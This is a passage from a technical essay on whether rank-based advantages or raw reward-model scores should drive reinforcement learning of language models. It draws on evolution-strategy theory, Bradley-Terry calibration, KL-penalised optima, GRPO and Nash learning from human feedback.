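Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, leaves the z-scores unchanged. A nonlinear order-preserving change can alter them if the group has at least three distinct scores, as the table of cubes and cube roots shows.

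A search method can have a stronger invariance than ranking provides. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies a method that counts how often each score has appeared during the search and prefers candidates with rare scores. In its simplest form, the algorithm holds one string of $s$ bits and makes a new one by flipping each bit with probability $1/s$. It adds one to the count for each string's score, then keeps the new string if its score's count is no higher than the old one's. The algorithm uses scores only as labels, so any one-to-one relabelling leaves the run unchanged, even one that scrambles their order. When Weise and colleagues replaced the scores with MD5 checksums, which look like random codes, the algorithm behaved as before.

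| Weights from | Unaffected by | Still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| score minus mean | a shift | sizes of gaps |
| z-scores | a shift and a change of unit | relative sizes of gaps |
| ranks | any strictly increasing function | order |
| frequencies | any one-to-one relabelling | which scores are equal |

The frequency method does not favour high scores over low ones. It runs identically on $f$ and $-f$, and the program records the best solution it finds. On OneMax, a test problem where the score is the number of ones in the string, some runs first moved towards worse solutions, then reversed direction, and kept alternating until they reached the optimum.

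This indifference helps when higher scores lead away from the optimum. On a problem called Trap, strings with more ones score higher almost everywhere, but the optimum is the string of all zeros. An ordinary algorithm of the same kind, which keeps the better string, needs on the order of $s^s$ evaluations on average for strings of $s$ bits. Trap is OneMax with the scores relabelled, so the frequency method solves both in the same time, which grew roughly as $s^2\ln s$ in the experiments. For 32 bits, the two expressions come to about $10^{48}$ and 3,500. On OneMax itself, where higher scores lead toward the optimum, the frequency method is slower than the ordinary algorithm by a factor that grows with $s$.

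The method performs worst when every solution has a different score. Weise and colleagues note that it then comes close to a random walk. Reward-model scores are real numbers that rarely repeat, so the strongest invariance in the table would be nearly useless for them. Each step down the table discards information, which helps only where that information would have misled the search. Ranking reward-model scores is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think that the sizes of the gaps between them are misleading.

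### An early parallel: learned fitness models

A version of this problem arose in evolution strategies before it arose in language models. When each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation, practitioners often train a faster surrogate model on the candidates they have already scored and use it to screen new ones. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates*, pointed out that fitting such a model to raw fitness values destroys the invariance of CMA-ES. Cubing the true fitness changes the surface that the regression fits, and the new surface may order unseen candidates differently, which ranking the model's outputs can't undo.

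They instead trained a support vector machine on the order of the evaluated points, requiring only that each point score better than the next one in the ranking by a fixed margin. This takes $N-1$ constraints for $N$ points, whereas comparing all pairs would take $N(N-1)/2$. The resulting algorithm gave almost identical results on the Schwefel function, a standard test problem, and on its fourth root once the stopping target matched. It also needed fewer evaluations on most test problems than two CMA-ES variants with surrogates fitted to function values, but it did poorly on Rastrigin, which has many local optima.

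A reward model is also a surrogate, for human judgement, and it also learns from comparisons. In the support vector machine, the margin is an arbitrary constant, so the size of the gap between two outputs has no particular meaning. Bradley-Terry training, by contrast, fits the size of the gap to how often annotators prefer one response to the other.

### The argument from comparisons to ranks

The case that Choi and colleagues make for rank-based advantages has roughly this structure:

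1. Reward models learn from comparisons.
2. So only the order of their scores is meaningful.
3. So the policy update should use only the order.

Premise 1 describes most reward models, though some learn from numerical ratings. Premise 2 is the weak step.

Solved for the score difference, the Bradley-Terry formula reads

$$r_1-r_2=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

where $p$ is the probability that annotators prefer response 1. The gap is the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 3 means a preference of 95.3%, but a gap of 0.1 means only 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. An update that uses only order treats these two predictions as the same fact.

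Suppose two sets of scores, $r$ and $r'$, predict the same probability for every pair of responses to a prompt. Each probability corresponds to exactly one score difference, so $r_1-r_2=r'_1-r'_2$ for every pair, and the two sets can differ only by a constant. Unlimited comparison data would therefore determine the scores up to one additive constant per prompt. Doubling scores of 1 and 2 raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, and cubing them raises it to 99.9%. Both changes preserve the order but contradict the data. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, state the equivalent fact for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several items. Its weights are exponentials of the scores, so adding a constant to every score multiplies every weight by the same positive factor.

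Bradley-Terry training therefore justifies invariance only to shifts in the score. Taken literally, this would mean subtracting the group mean and normalizing no further. Even z-scores discard the overall size of the score gaps, which the Bradley-Terry model does identify, because they give a group with gaps of 0.1 the same advantages as a group with gaps of 3 in the same proportions.

Premise 2 looks plausible partly because "relative" has two meanings. A reward model's scores are relative in that a single score means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a score is not a probability that the response is correct. But this doesn't make the scores merely ordinal, just as the time between two dates is meaningful even though the calendar's zero is arbitrary. Choi and colleagues object that existing methods rely on absolute rewards while reward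 models are good at comparisons, but GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so absolute levels have no effect on its advantages.

Several reward functions often fit the training data equally well, even with infinite data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proposes comparing what a data source leaves undetermined about the reward with what the downstream task is insensitive to. If the task is insensitive to everything the data leave undetermined, the ambiguity does no harm.

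Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, an unknown shift in the reward can do harm. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes tasks that end early on success or failure, where adding a constant to the reward can change which policies are best without changing any preference probability. A positive constant at every step, for example, rewards an agent for prolonging the task. A language model that gets one score per complete response doesn't have this problem, and subtracting the group mean already removes the unknown shift, so ranking isn't needed for that purpose.

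### How far to trust the gaps

Defenders of ranking, such as Choi and colleagues, can reply that this applies to an ideal reward model, and that real ones may get the gaps wrong. There is a good theoretical reason to worry about this, because the size of a gap comes from disagreement among annotators. If the better response won every comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss would keep falling as the gaps grew, and no finite set of scores would fit best. The sizes would then depend on the length of training and the details of the network. Real annotators disagree, but many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the network has to estimate the rate of disagreement from similar pairs.

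Whether it succeeds is a question of calibration. A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs where it predicts an 80% preference, annotators choose the favoured response 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{N_b}{N}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in bin } b-\text{average prediction in bin } b\big| ,$$

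where $N_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that report their own uncertainty, enters every pair twice, once in each order, so that both directions of a preference count.

Thies and colleagues measured calibration for models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a reward model scores four responses to a prompt and should put the right one first. They turned the four scores into probabilities with

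$$P(\text{response } i \text{ is best})=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^4 e^{r_j}}$$

and compared these probabilities with the benchmark's answers. The models with the best calibration also tended to have high accuracy, but the correlation was imperfect, so a model can be good at picking winners and still misjudge how sure to be.

The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can ruin an otherwise good answer in mathematics or precise instruction following, while quality in the other two tasks comes in degrees. If they are right, gap sizes are most informative on the kind of open-ended task for which developers need a reward model.

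This evidence gives some reason to distrust the score gaps, but it doesn't show that using ranks would fix the problem. The benchmark has a designated right answer, so the test doesn't measure how divided annotators would be between two acceptable responses. Thies and colleagues also leave the effect of miscalibration on fine-tuning to future work.

We also can't tell from a calibration error what kind of distortion produced it, and the right remedy depends on the kind. If the reward model doubles every gap, z-scores remove the distortion completely, as would halving the scores after a check against held-out comparisons. If it bends the scale, for instance by squeezing the scores of good responses together and spreading those of bad ones apart, ranks are ideal because the order is right and only the gaps are wrong. If the errors are random and differ from one response to the next, they corrupt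 the order as well as the gaps.

Random errors do most of their damage to the order of responses that are nearly tied. Say each score carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the true gap is 3, the wrong response comes out ahead about once in 90,000 times. When it is 0.1, this happens 44% of the time. Choi and colleagues present it as an advantage of their method that it amplifies "small but reliable ordinal differences". Under Bradley-Terry, however, a small difference is a prediction that annotators will split almost evenly. If the model is overconfident, as a miscalibrated model may well be, the true split is more even still. The order of near-ties is the least reliable part of a reward model's output, and ranking gives it as much weight as any other part. (The effect on the size of updates is a separate matter.)

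### What ranks put in place of the gaps

Even if the gaps were worthless, step 3 would need more support, because ranking doesn't avoid a decision about magnitudes. Choi and colleagues space their advantages evenly from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. For three responses that score 3.1, 3.0 and 0, the different weights are:

| | Score 3.1 | Score 3.0 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | 0.74 | 0.67 | −1.41 |
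| evenly spaced rank | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The reward model predicts that annotators would barely distinguish the top two responses and would strongly prefer either one to the third, and the z-scores reflect this. The rank weights put the middle response halfway between the other two and give it no reinforcement. Logarithmic weights like those of CMA-ES would imply another spacing. Comparisons that give only order can't determine which spacing is right, so the developer chooses one in advance and applies it to every prompt.

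There are also options between trusting the gaps fully and ignoring them. Both simple schemes average something over pairs of responses:

$$\text{score minus mean: } w_i=\frac1n\sum_{j}(r_i-r_j)\qquad\quad \text{linear ranks: } w_i=\frac{1}{2(n-1)}\sum_{j}\mathrm{sign}(r_i-r_j).$$

Replacing the difference or its sign with the predicted win probability gives a compromise:

$$w_i=\frac1n\sum_{j}\Big[\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac12\Big].$$

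A gap of 0.1 then contributes 0.025 to the sum, a gap of 3 contributes 0.45, and a gap of 10 contributes just under 0.5. Very large gaps count for little more than large ones, much as with ranks, but near-ties count for almost nothing. These weights are invariant only to shifts, the invariance that Bradley-Terry training supports, and they depend on calibration. Justifying ranks therefore requires a reason to distrust small gaps as well as large ones.

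### A case where only comparisons exist

Preference-based evolutionary direct policy search, a reinforcement-learning method from 2014, converts comparisons into ranks. Its developers tested it on a simulated cancer treatment in which a policy chooses a dose each month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but makes the patient sicker. Earlier work had given each outcome a numerical reward, with −60 for a death. The developers considered these numbers arbitrary and compared whole treatment histories instead. A history in which the patient survives beats one in which the patient dies, and two histories that end in death are incomparable. If the patient survives in both, one history is better if it is at least as good on both worst toxicity and final tumour size, and better on at least one.

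These rules yield no scores, so there are no score gaps to keep or discard. The developers chose CMA-ES as the optimiser because it needs only a ranking of its candidates. They used seven candidates per generation and kept the best three.

The method has to rank policies, but the comparisons are between histories, and one policy leads to different histories for different patients. Policy A therefore counts as beating policy B if a random history from A is more likely to win than lose against a random history from B. This relation can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so the method ranks each policy by how many of the others it beats.

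Over roughly the first 4,000 simulated treatments, policies trained on preferences kept more patients alive than policies trained on numerical rewards. In a second version of the simulation with a lower death rate, the preference-trained policies earned no more numerical reward than random or constant doses but had the highest survival rate. The developers concluded that the numerical reward did not capture the real objective in that version.

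The method also keeps simulating patients until a statistical bound shows, with a chosen confidence, which three policies are best. The number of simulations needed to settle a pair grows with the inverse square of its margin over 50%, so a pair at 52.5% needs about 330 times as many as a pair at 95.3%. Some close pairs stay unsettled because each policy is limited to 100 simulations per generation. Rank-based training on reward-model scores has no comparable step, since it orders each group using a single score per response.

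## Whether ranking changes what training converges to

An algorithm that uses only the order of scores runs identically on $f$ and $g(f)$ for any strictly increasing $g$, so it converges to the same result on both. This is correct in classical optimisation, because the point with the highest $f$ also has the highest $g(f)$. But language-model training usually maximises an average score minus a penalty, and under that objective $f$ and $g(f)$ can have different best policies. When they do, an algorithm that returns the same policy for both must miss the best policy for at least one of them.

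### Why the goal survives in classical optimisation

The average fitness of a search distribution can't exceed the fitness of the best point $x^*$. In a successful run, a Gaussian approaches this maximum by moving its mean to $x^*$ and shrinking. Replacing $f$ with $g(f)$ or with rank weights changes how the algorithm scores the intermediate distributions, but the best distribution is still the one concentrated on $x^*$.

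The choice of weights does affect what improves during training. Gradient ascent normally makes progress because its objective is fixed. Rank weights redefine the objective at every step, so going uphill on the current objective isn't guaranteed to improve any fixed measure. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2013) gives such a guarantee for truncation selection with large populations and a broad class of distributions. If the algorithm gives equal weight to the top fraction $q$ of candidates and none to the rest, the score that separates the two groups never gets worse, for any step size up to 1. With $q=\tfrac12$, that score is the median. With weights proportional to raw fitness, the average score never gets worse.

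The median and average scores can move in opposite directions for a while, but once the distribution has shrunk to a point, both equal the score of that point. This holds only if each candidate has a fixed score, the distribution is free to shrink, and there is only one problem to solve. Language-model training can violate all three conditions.

### Noisy scores

Suppose option A always scores 1, while option B scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of direct comparisons, so in a population of one A and one B, any rank weights favour A on average.

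Centred linear ranks favour A in large populations too, where a candidate's weight, up to scale, is the probability that it beats a random draw minus the probability that it loses to one. If B makes up a share $s$ of the distribution, A's average weight is $0.6s-0.4s=0.2s$ and B's is $-0.2(1-s)$. The difference is 0.2 for every $s$, so the search keeps moving towards A until B has disappeared. A search that starts with mostly B ends with an average score of 1, down from nearly 4.

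The exact shape of the rank weights barely matters on a smooth slope, but here it determines where the search converges. With a large population, truncation at the top half also converges to A, but truncation at the top fifth converges to B. Akimoto and Ollivier's guarantee explains why. The median score is 1 for A and 0 for B, while the score that the best fifth of draws reach is 1 for A and 10 for B. The logarithmic weights that CMA-ES uses for the mean also favour B, whatever the mix, because they put so much weight on the top ranks.

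Ollivier and colleagues analyse noise by treating the random seed behind each score as an extra coordinate of the search space that the search distribution cannot control. Ranking noisy scores is then the same as ranking exact scores in the larger space, so results such as the consistency theorem still hold. As the population grows, the update converges to one in which each candidate has its average weight over the noise. Noise affects the update even with infinitely many samples, because these average weights are flatter than the weights without noise. If A always beat B, the difference between their linear weights would be 1 instead of 0.2.

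They also describe a variant that evaluates each candidate several times, averages its quantile, and then applies the selection function. For linear weights, this gives the same result as before. Favouring the option with the higher mean requires averaging the scores themselves before ranking. Two evaluations are enough here, since the average of two draws from B exceeds 1 whenever either draw is a 10, which happens 64% of the time.

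A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the score of a complete response isn't noisy in this sense. Noise enters when the judge is random, or when an evolution strategy tests each perturbed model on a fresh sample of prompts. It also enters within a response, because the rest is still undecided when the policy writes the opening sentence. A cautious opening might always lead to a mediocre answer, while an ambitious one leads to an excellent answer 40% of the time and to a failure otherwise. Every token gets the advantage of the whole response, so linear ranks make the ambitious opening rarer. The policy then gets less practice at finishing ambitious answers, which it might have learned to do reliably.

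Whether it is a mistake to prefer A depends on what the numbers mean. Taking cube roots leaves A at 1 and turns B's 10 into 2.15, so B's average falls to 0.86 and A becomes better on average too. Economists describe such choices with utility functions, and a concave function, which grows ever more slowly, represents aversion to risk. The spacing of rank weights also sets an attitude to risk, perhaps without the developer noticing.

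In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) chose the attitude deliberately. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. Before adding the two, they doubled harmlessness scores below zero and replaced each harmlessness score $r$ above zero with $\ln(1+r)$. A larger model acting as judge compared the trained model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it rated the
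first model's responses better on harmlessness in 75% of comparisons and better on helpfulness in 52%. The transformation preserves the order of the harmlessness scores but can change the order of the sums, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of score sizes.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty stops the policy from shrinking to a single response, even with noise-free scores. For one prompt, training maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy. Define

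$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and it depends on every score gap. Training multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model and $\beta=1$, that factor is the odds that annotators prefer the first response to the second.

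If three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy score 0, 1 and 5, their optimal probabilities at $\beta=1$ are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. If they score 0, 1 and 2 instead, the probabilities are 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%. The order is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only ranks has to treat them identically. It can match one of these optima with a suitable $\beta$, but not both with the same $\beta$.

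### Ranking against the reference policy

The policy a rank-based method converges to depends on which responses it ranks against. The simpler case is ranking against responses from the reference policy. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) does this by replacing each score with the fraction $u$ of reference responses that score no higher, so the best responses have $u$ close to 1.

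If scores practically never tie, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference policy, whatever the original scores looked like. The normaliser is then an ordinary integral:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

A response at quantile $u$ therefore has its probability multiplied by

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)},$$

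and the largest possible factor, at $u=1$, is $1/\big(\beta(1-e^{-1/\beta})\big)$. At $\beta=0.1$, this is almost exactly 10. A response that the reference policy writes once in a million times can become at most a one-in-100,000 response, however good it is. With raw scores there is no such cap. If every other response scored 0, a score of about 1.4 would be enough to give this one half of the total probability.

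Best-of-$N$ sampling has a similar cap. It draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, which multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$, which is at most $N$. A reward of $\log u$ produces exactly this policy with $N=1/\beta+1$, because $e^{(\log u)/\beta}=u^{1/\beta}$. Matrenok and colleagues use this to interpret their own optimum as approximately best-of-$N$, which at $\beta=0.1$ means the best of 11.

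They accept that the transformation changes the optimal policy, but they make it for a practical reason. Their method fits the policy directly to the formula for $\pi^*$, so it needs $Z$. They calculate that if raw scores followed a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate of $Z$ at $\beta=0.1$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Nearly all of $Z$ would come from responses that score around 10 standard deviations above the mean, and the optimal policy would write mostly such responses. No training run reaches that policy, so in cases like this the exact optimum for raw scores is a poor guide to what training on them achieves, and aiming at a different optimum loses less than the formulas suggest.

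### Ranking against the current policy

Group-based training ranks each response against other samples from the current policy $\pi$, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Let $P(y\succ\pi)$ be the probability that response $y$ outscores a random response from $\pi$, counting ties as half. The other responses in the group are independent draws from $\pi$, so for any group size, the expected centred linear rank weight of $y$ is half its chance of winning minus half its chance of losing, which equals $P(y\succ\pi)-\tfrac12$.

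When training comes to rest, the push from these weights and the pull of the KL penalty must balance. For a policy free to set the probability of each response separately, this means that $P(y\succ\pi)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ has the same value for every response. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\beta}.$$

The policy appears on both sides, so this is a fixed-point equation. If scores never tie, it has an explicit solution. Let $u$ again be a response's quantile under the reference policy, and $G(u)$ its quantile under the trained policy, which equals its win probability. Then $G'(u)$ is the factor by which training multiplies the response's probability, and the equation becomes $G'=e^{G/\beta}/Z$ with $G(0)=0$ and $G(1)=1$. The solution has

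$$G'(u)=\frac{\beta c}{1-cu},\qquad c=1-e^{-1/\beta}.$$

The table compares the two optima at $\beta=0.1$.

| | Ranked against the reference policy | Ranked against the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for the best response | 10 | 2,200 |
| Factor for the worst response | 1/2,200 | 1/10 |
| Share of responses from the reference's top 10% | 63% | 77% |
| Share of responses from the reference's top 1% | 10% | 54% |

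A response in the top 1% under the reference policy already beats at least 99% of that policy's samples, so a better response can raise the win rate by at most one percentage point. Against samples from an improved policy, the same two responses can have very different win rates. Mediocre responses all lose to almost every sample from the improved policy, so training no longer distinguishes among them and the worst ones stay more common than one might expect.

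These numbers depend on the scale of the weights. The advantages used by Choi and colleagues run from 2 to −2, four times the range of centred linear ranks, so with the same penalty $\beta$ must be 0.4 to reach the same fixed point. If $\beta$ is small compared with the spread of the weights, nearly all the probability goes to the best response under any scheme, so the choice of scheme matters much less. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.1$, the top response gets over 99.9% with either set of raw scores, 96% with ranks against the reference policy, and about 99% with ranks against the current policy.

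### A game of pairwise wins

The fixed point also solves a game. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a model to win comparisons without giving responses individual scores. Two players each choose a policy, and the first receives

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

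where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The second player's payoff is one minus this. Against a fixed opponent, the first player faces the same KL-penalised problem as before, with $P(y\succ\pi')$ as the reward, so the best reply is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi')/\beta}$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best replies to each other. When both players use the same policy, that condition is the fixed-point equation above.

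Munos and colleagues proved that the equilibrium exists and is unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a game theory concept in which players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best. Training may not reach it, because policies that learn by playing against themselves can circle the equilibrium. To prevent this, Munos and colleagues have the policy play against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. They proved that, for a policy that can set each probability freely, the divergence from the equilibrium then shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps.

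Rank-based training on reward-model scores corresponds to a cruder version of this game, in which the higher-scoring response gets a full win. In the original, the payoff $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$, so a response that 52.5% of people prefer gains 0.525. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, weights that average $\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac12$ over the group would restore the original payoffs, which gives that compromise between ranks and raw scores a clear objective.

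Even with correct preference probabilities, maximising the win rate can conflict with maximising the average score. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$. An unconstrained policy always gives the second response, which is best by both measures. But some limitation might force the policy to give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, much as a change to a network's parameters can raise the probability of good and bad answers together. Giving the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third then yields an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. However, the third response wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture, so a policy trained to win comparisons would always give it. With ranks, the higher-scoring response always wins, so the third response wins two thirds of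 comparisons against the mixture.

### Z-scores move the optimum too

GRPO, a standard method, doesn't converge to the optimum for raw scores either, which weakens the case against ranks. In a group of two, its z-scores are always 1 and −1, so they depend only on rank. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies GRPO converges to for groups of two and for larger groups. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ by $\beta\sigma$, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on fewer responses and $\sigma$ falls.

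They also found that GRPO's penalty correctly estimates the value of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ when the samples come from the current policy, but its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. At convergence, GRPO therefore multiplies a response's reference probability by $1/(1-A(y)/\beta)$, where $A(y)$ is the response's expected advantage, rather than by an exponential.

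When a question has two possible answers with fixed scores, z-scoring cancels out the size of the gap between them. The better answer ends with a probability of at least $1-\beta$ in groups of two and at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ in very large groups. At the common setting of $\beta=0.04$, these bounds are 96% and 99.8%. They hold however small the gap is and however rare the better answer was under the reference policy, as long as its probability wasn't zero. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation leads to the optimum for raw scores, if the penalty has the intended gradient. With three or more distinct scores, z-scores still reflect the relative sizes of the gaps.

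### What the right order guarantees

Ranking can't make the policy worse than the reference if the order is right. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward rank-preserving if it puts one response above another whenever the true reward does. The paper proves that the KL-penalised optimum for any such reward has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The theorem assumes only that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward.

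A short argument shows why. Let $h(y)=\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. Since $h$ averages to 1 under the reference policy, the improvement in average true reward is the covariance of $r_{\text{true}}$ and $h$:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)-r_{\text{true}}(y')\big)\big(h(y)-h(y')\big)\Big].$$

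The factor $h$ rises with the reward used in training. If that reward orders responses correctly, the two differences never have opposite signs, so the expectation is positive. The same argument applies to ranks against the current policy, because win probabilities also rise with the score.

Nishimori and colleagues needed the theorem to justify training losses that tolerate mislabelled comparisons but recover only the order of the rewards. Beating the reference policy is a sensible minimum for that purpose. But the theorem doesn't show how large the improvement is, and it requires the right order for every pair of responses with different true rewards, including the near-ties that a reward model is most likely to get wrong.

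The guarantee allows very different average scores, as the three responses that score 0, 1 and 5 show. The reference policy averages 2. At $\beta=1$, training on raw scores raises this average to 4.90, but training on quantiles under the reference policy raises it only to 2.56, because the trained policy gives the top response a probability of 45%.

Much of that shortfall is due to scale. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to about 0.093 for the quantile reward, the policy moves as far from the reference as the raw-score optimum does, with a divergence of 0.97, and averages 4.89. For one prompt, ranking loses almost nothing once $\beta$ is right. The problem arises when the same $\beta$ is also used for the prompt with scores 0, 1 and 2. Quantile training changes the probabilities there in exactly the same way, raising the top response to 97%, whereas the optimum for raw scores at $\beta=1$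 is 66.5%. The average score rises from 1 to 1.97, but subtracting the divergence of 0.97 leaves an objective of 1.00, the same as without any training. The raw-score optimum reaches 1.31.

### Many prompts, one set of parameters

If scores are replaced by their quantiles under the reference policy, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference is the same for every prompt whose scores don't tie, about $\ln(1/\beta)-1$ for small $\beta$. With raw scores, the policy moves further from the reference on prompts whose responses differ more in score.

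The same difference appears in each update. Ranking within a prompt gives every prompt the same list of weights, as long as its scores don't tie. Z-scores also weight prompts nearly equally, since their squares always sum to the group size and the sum of their absolute values varies only a little between prompts. Replacing z-scores with ranks therefore hardly changes the balance between prompts. Subtracting only the mean, by contrast, gives a prompt ten times as much influence on the update if the gaps between its scores are ten times as large.

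This balance matters because all prompts share the same parameters, and an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. Suppose a more elaborate style of answer scores 0.1 higher than a plain one on 60% of prompts and 3 lower on the other 40%. Its average score is then 1.14 points lower. If training ranks plain and elaborate answers within each prompt, the elaborate style ranks higher more often, and the policy moves towards it. This is the same problem as with options A and B, with prompts in place of random seeds. An evolution strategy avoids it by adding up each model's scores over the prompts before ranking the totals, provided that every model answers the same representative set.

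Equal weighting also prevents some prompts from dominating training just because the reward model happens to spread their scores more widely. Bradley-Terry gaps are log-odds, so in principle a gap of 3 means the same on every prompt. But a reward model might spread its scores ten times as widely on programming questions as on requests for advice, and programming would then dominate training if raw gaps were used.

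### How contextual evolution strategies handled it

This problem also arises when evolution strategies are used in robotics. In a contextual optimisation problem, the best solution depends on a context that the optimiser can observe but not choose. *Contextual Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolutionary Strategies* (Abdolmaleki, Price and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a simulated robot learning forehand strokes in table tennis, where the context is the speed of the incoming ball. Its version of CMA-ES makes the mean of the search distribution a linear function of the context, and each candidate plays one ball.

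Contexts vary continuously, so no two candidates face the same ball and the algorithm can't rank within a context. Ranking all the returns together would mostly reward candidates that happened to get an easy ball. The algorithm therefore uses regression to predict the average return for each context, subtracts that prediction from each candidate's return, and ranks the differences across all contexts. Without the subtraction, the algorithm found no good solution on two standard test functions with a context added.

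A developer could treat prompts the same way by subtracting each prompt's mean score and then ranking all responses in the batch together. Suppose one prompt's responses score 0, 1 and 5, and another's score 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows the share of the total absolute weight that falls on the prompt with the larger score gaps.

| Weights | Share |
|---|---|
| score minus prompt mean | 91% |
| z-scores within each prompt | 50% |
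| linear ranks within each prompt | 50% |
| prompt mean subtracted, then linear ranks over the batch | 72% |

Pooled ranks still give more weight to prompts whose scores vary more, while no single response can exceed the top rank weight. However, they lose part of the invariance. Cubing the original scores can change the order of their differences from the prompt mean, so the method is invariant only to order-preserving changes made after the mean is subtracted.

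Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tried weights that depend on the size of the differences in return. These weights are proportional to $e^{(R-V)/\eta}$, where $R$ is the return, $V$ is the return predicted for the context, and $\eta$ is a temperature derived from a limit on the KL divergence of each update. They have the same exponential form as the KL-penalised optimum. In table tennis, combining them with the CMA-ES rules for updating the distribution gave a slightly better final solution than rank weights. Both versions learned the task, while ordinary CMA-ES, which ignores the context, failed.

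Training on many contexts could help with a single difficult one. Ordinary CMA-ES, trained only on a ball that bounced near the edge of the table, learned to hit the ball but not to return it to the other side. The contextual version, trained on a range of balls that included easier ones, learned to return it. A method that gave weight only to contexts with large differences in reward might lose some of this benefit, though the experiment didn't vary the weighting.

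Sekino, Uchida and Shirakawa (2025), in *Warm Starting of CMA-ES for Contextual Optimization Problems*, also avoid a shared model, arguing that a single function from contexts to solutions is limited in what it can represent. They run a separate search for each new context and use the solutions to earlier contexts to choose its starting distribution. Each search has one objective and can shrink to one point, so ranking can't change its goal. A language model has to answer every prompt with the same parameters, so its developers still have to decide how much each prompt should count.

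## Robustness to outliers

When an update weights candidates by raw score, one that scores far above the rest can determine almost the whole step. Rank weights have a fixed maximum, so an outlier gets no more weight than any other top-ranked candidate would. This argument holds at any population size and doesn't assume anything about where training converges. But evolution strategy researchers were comparing ranks with raw scores, whereas language-model developers mostly use z-scores, which already limit how much one response can influence the update.

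### The claim and the evidence for it

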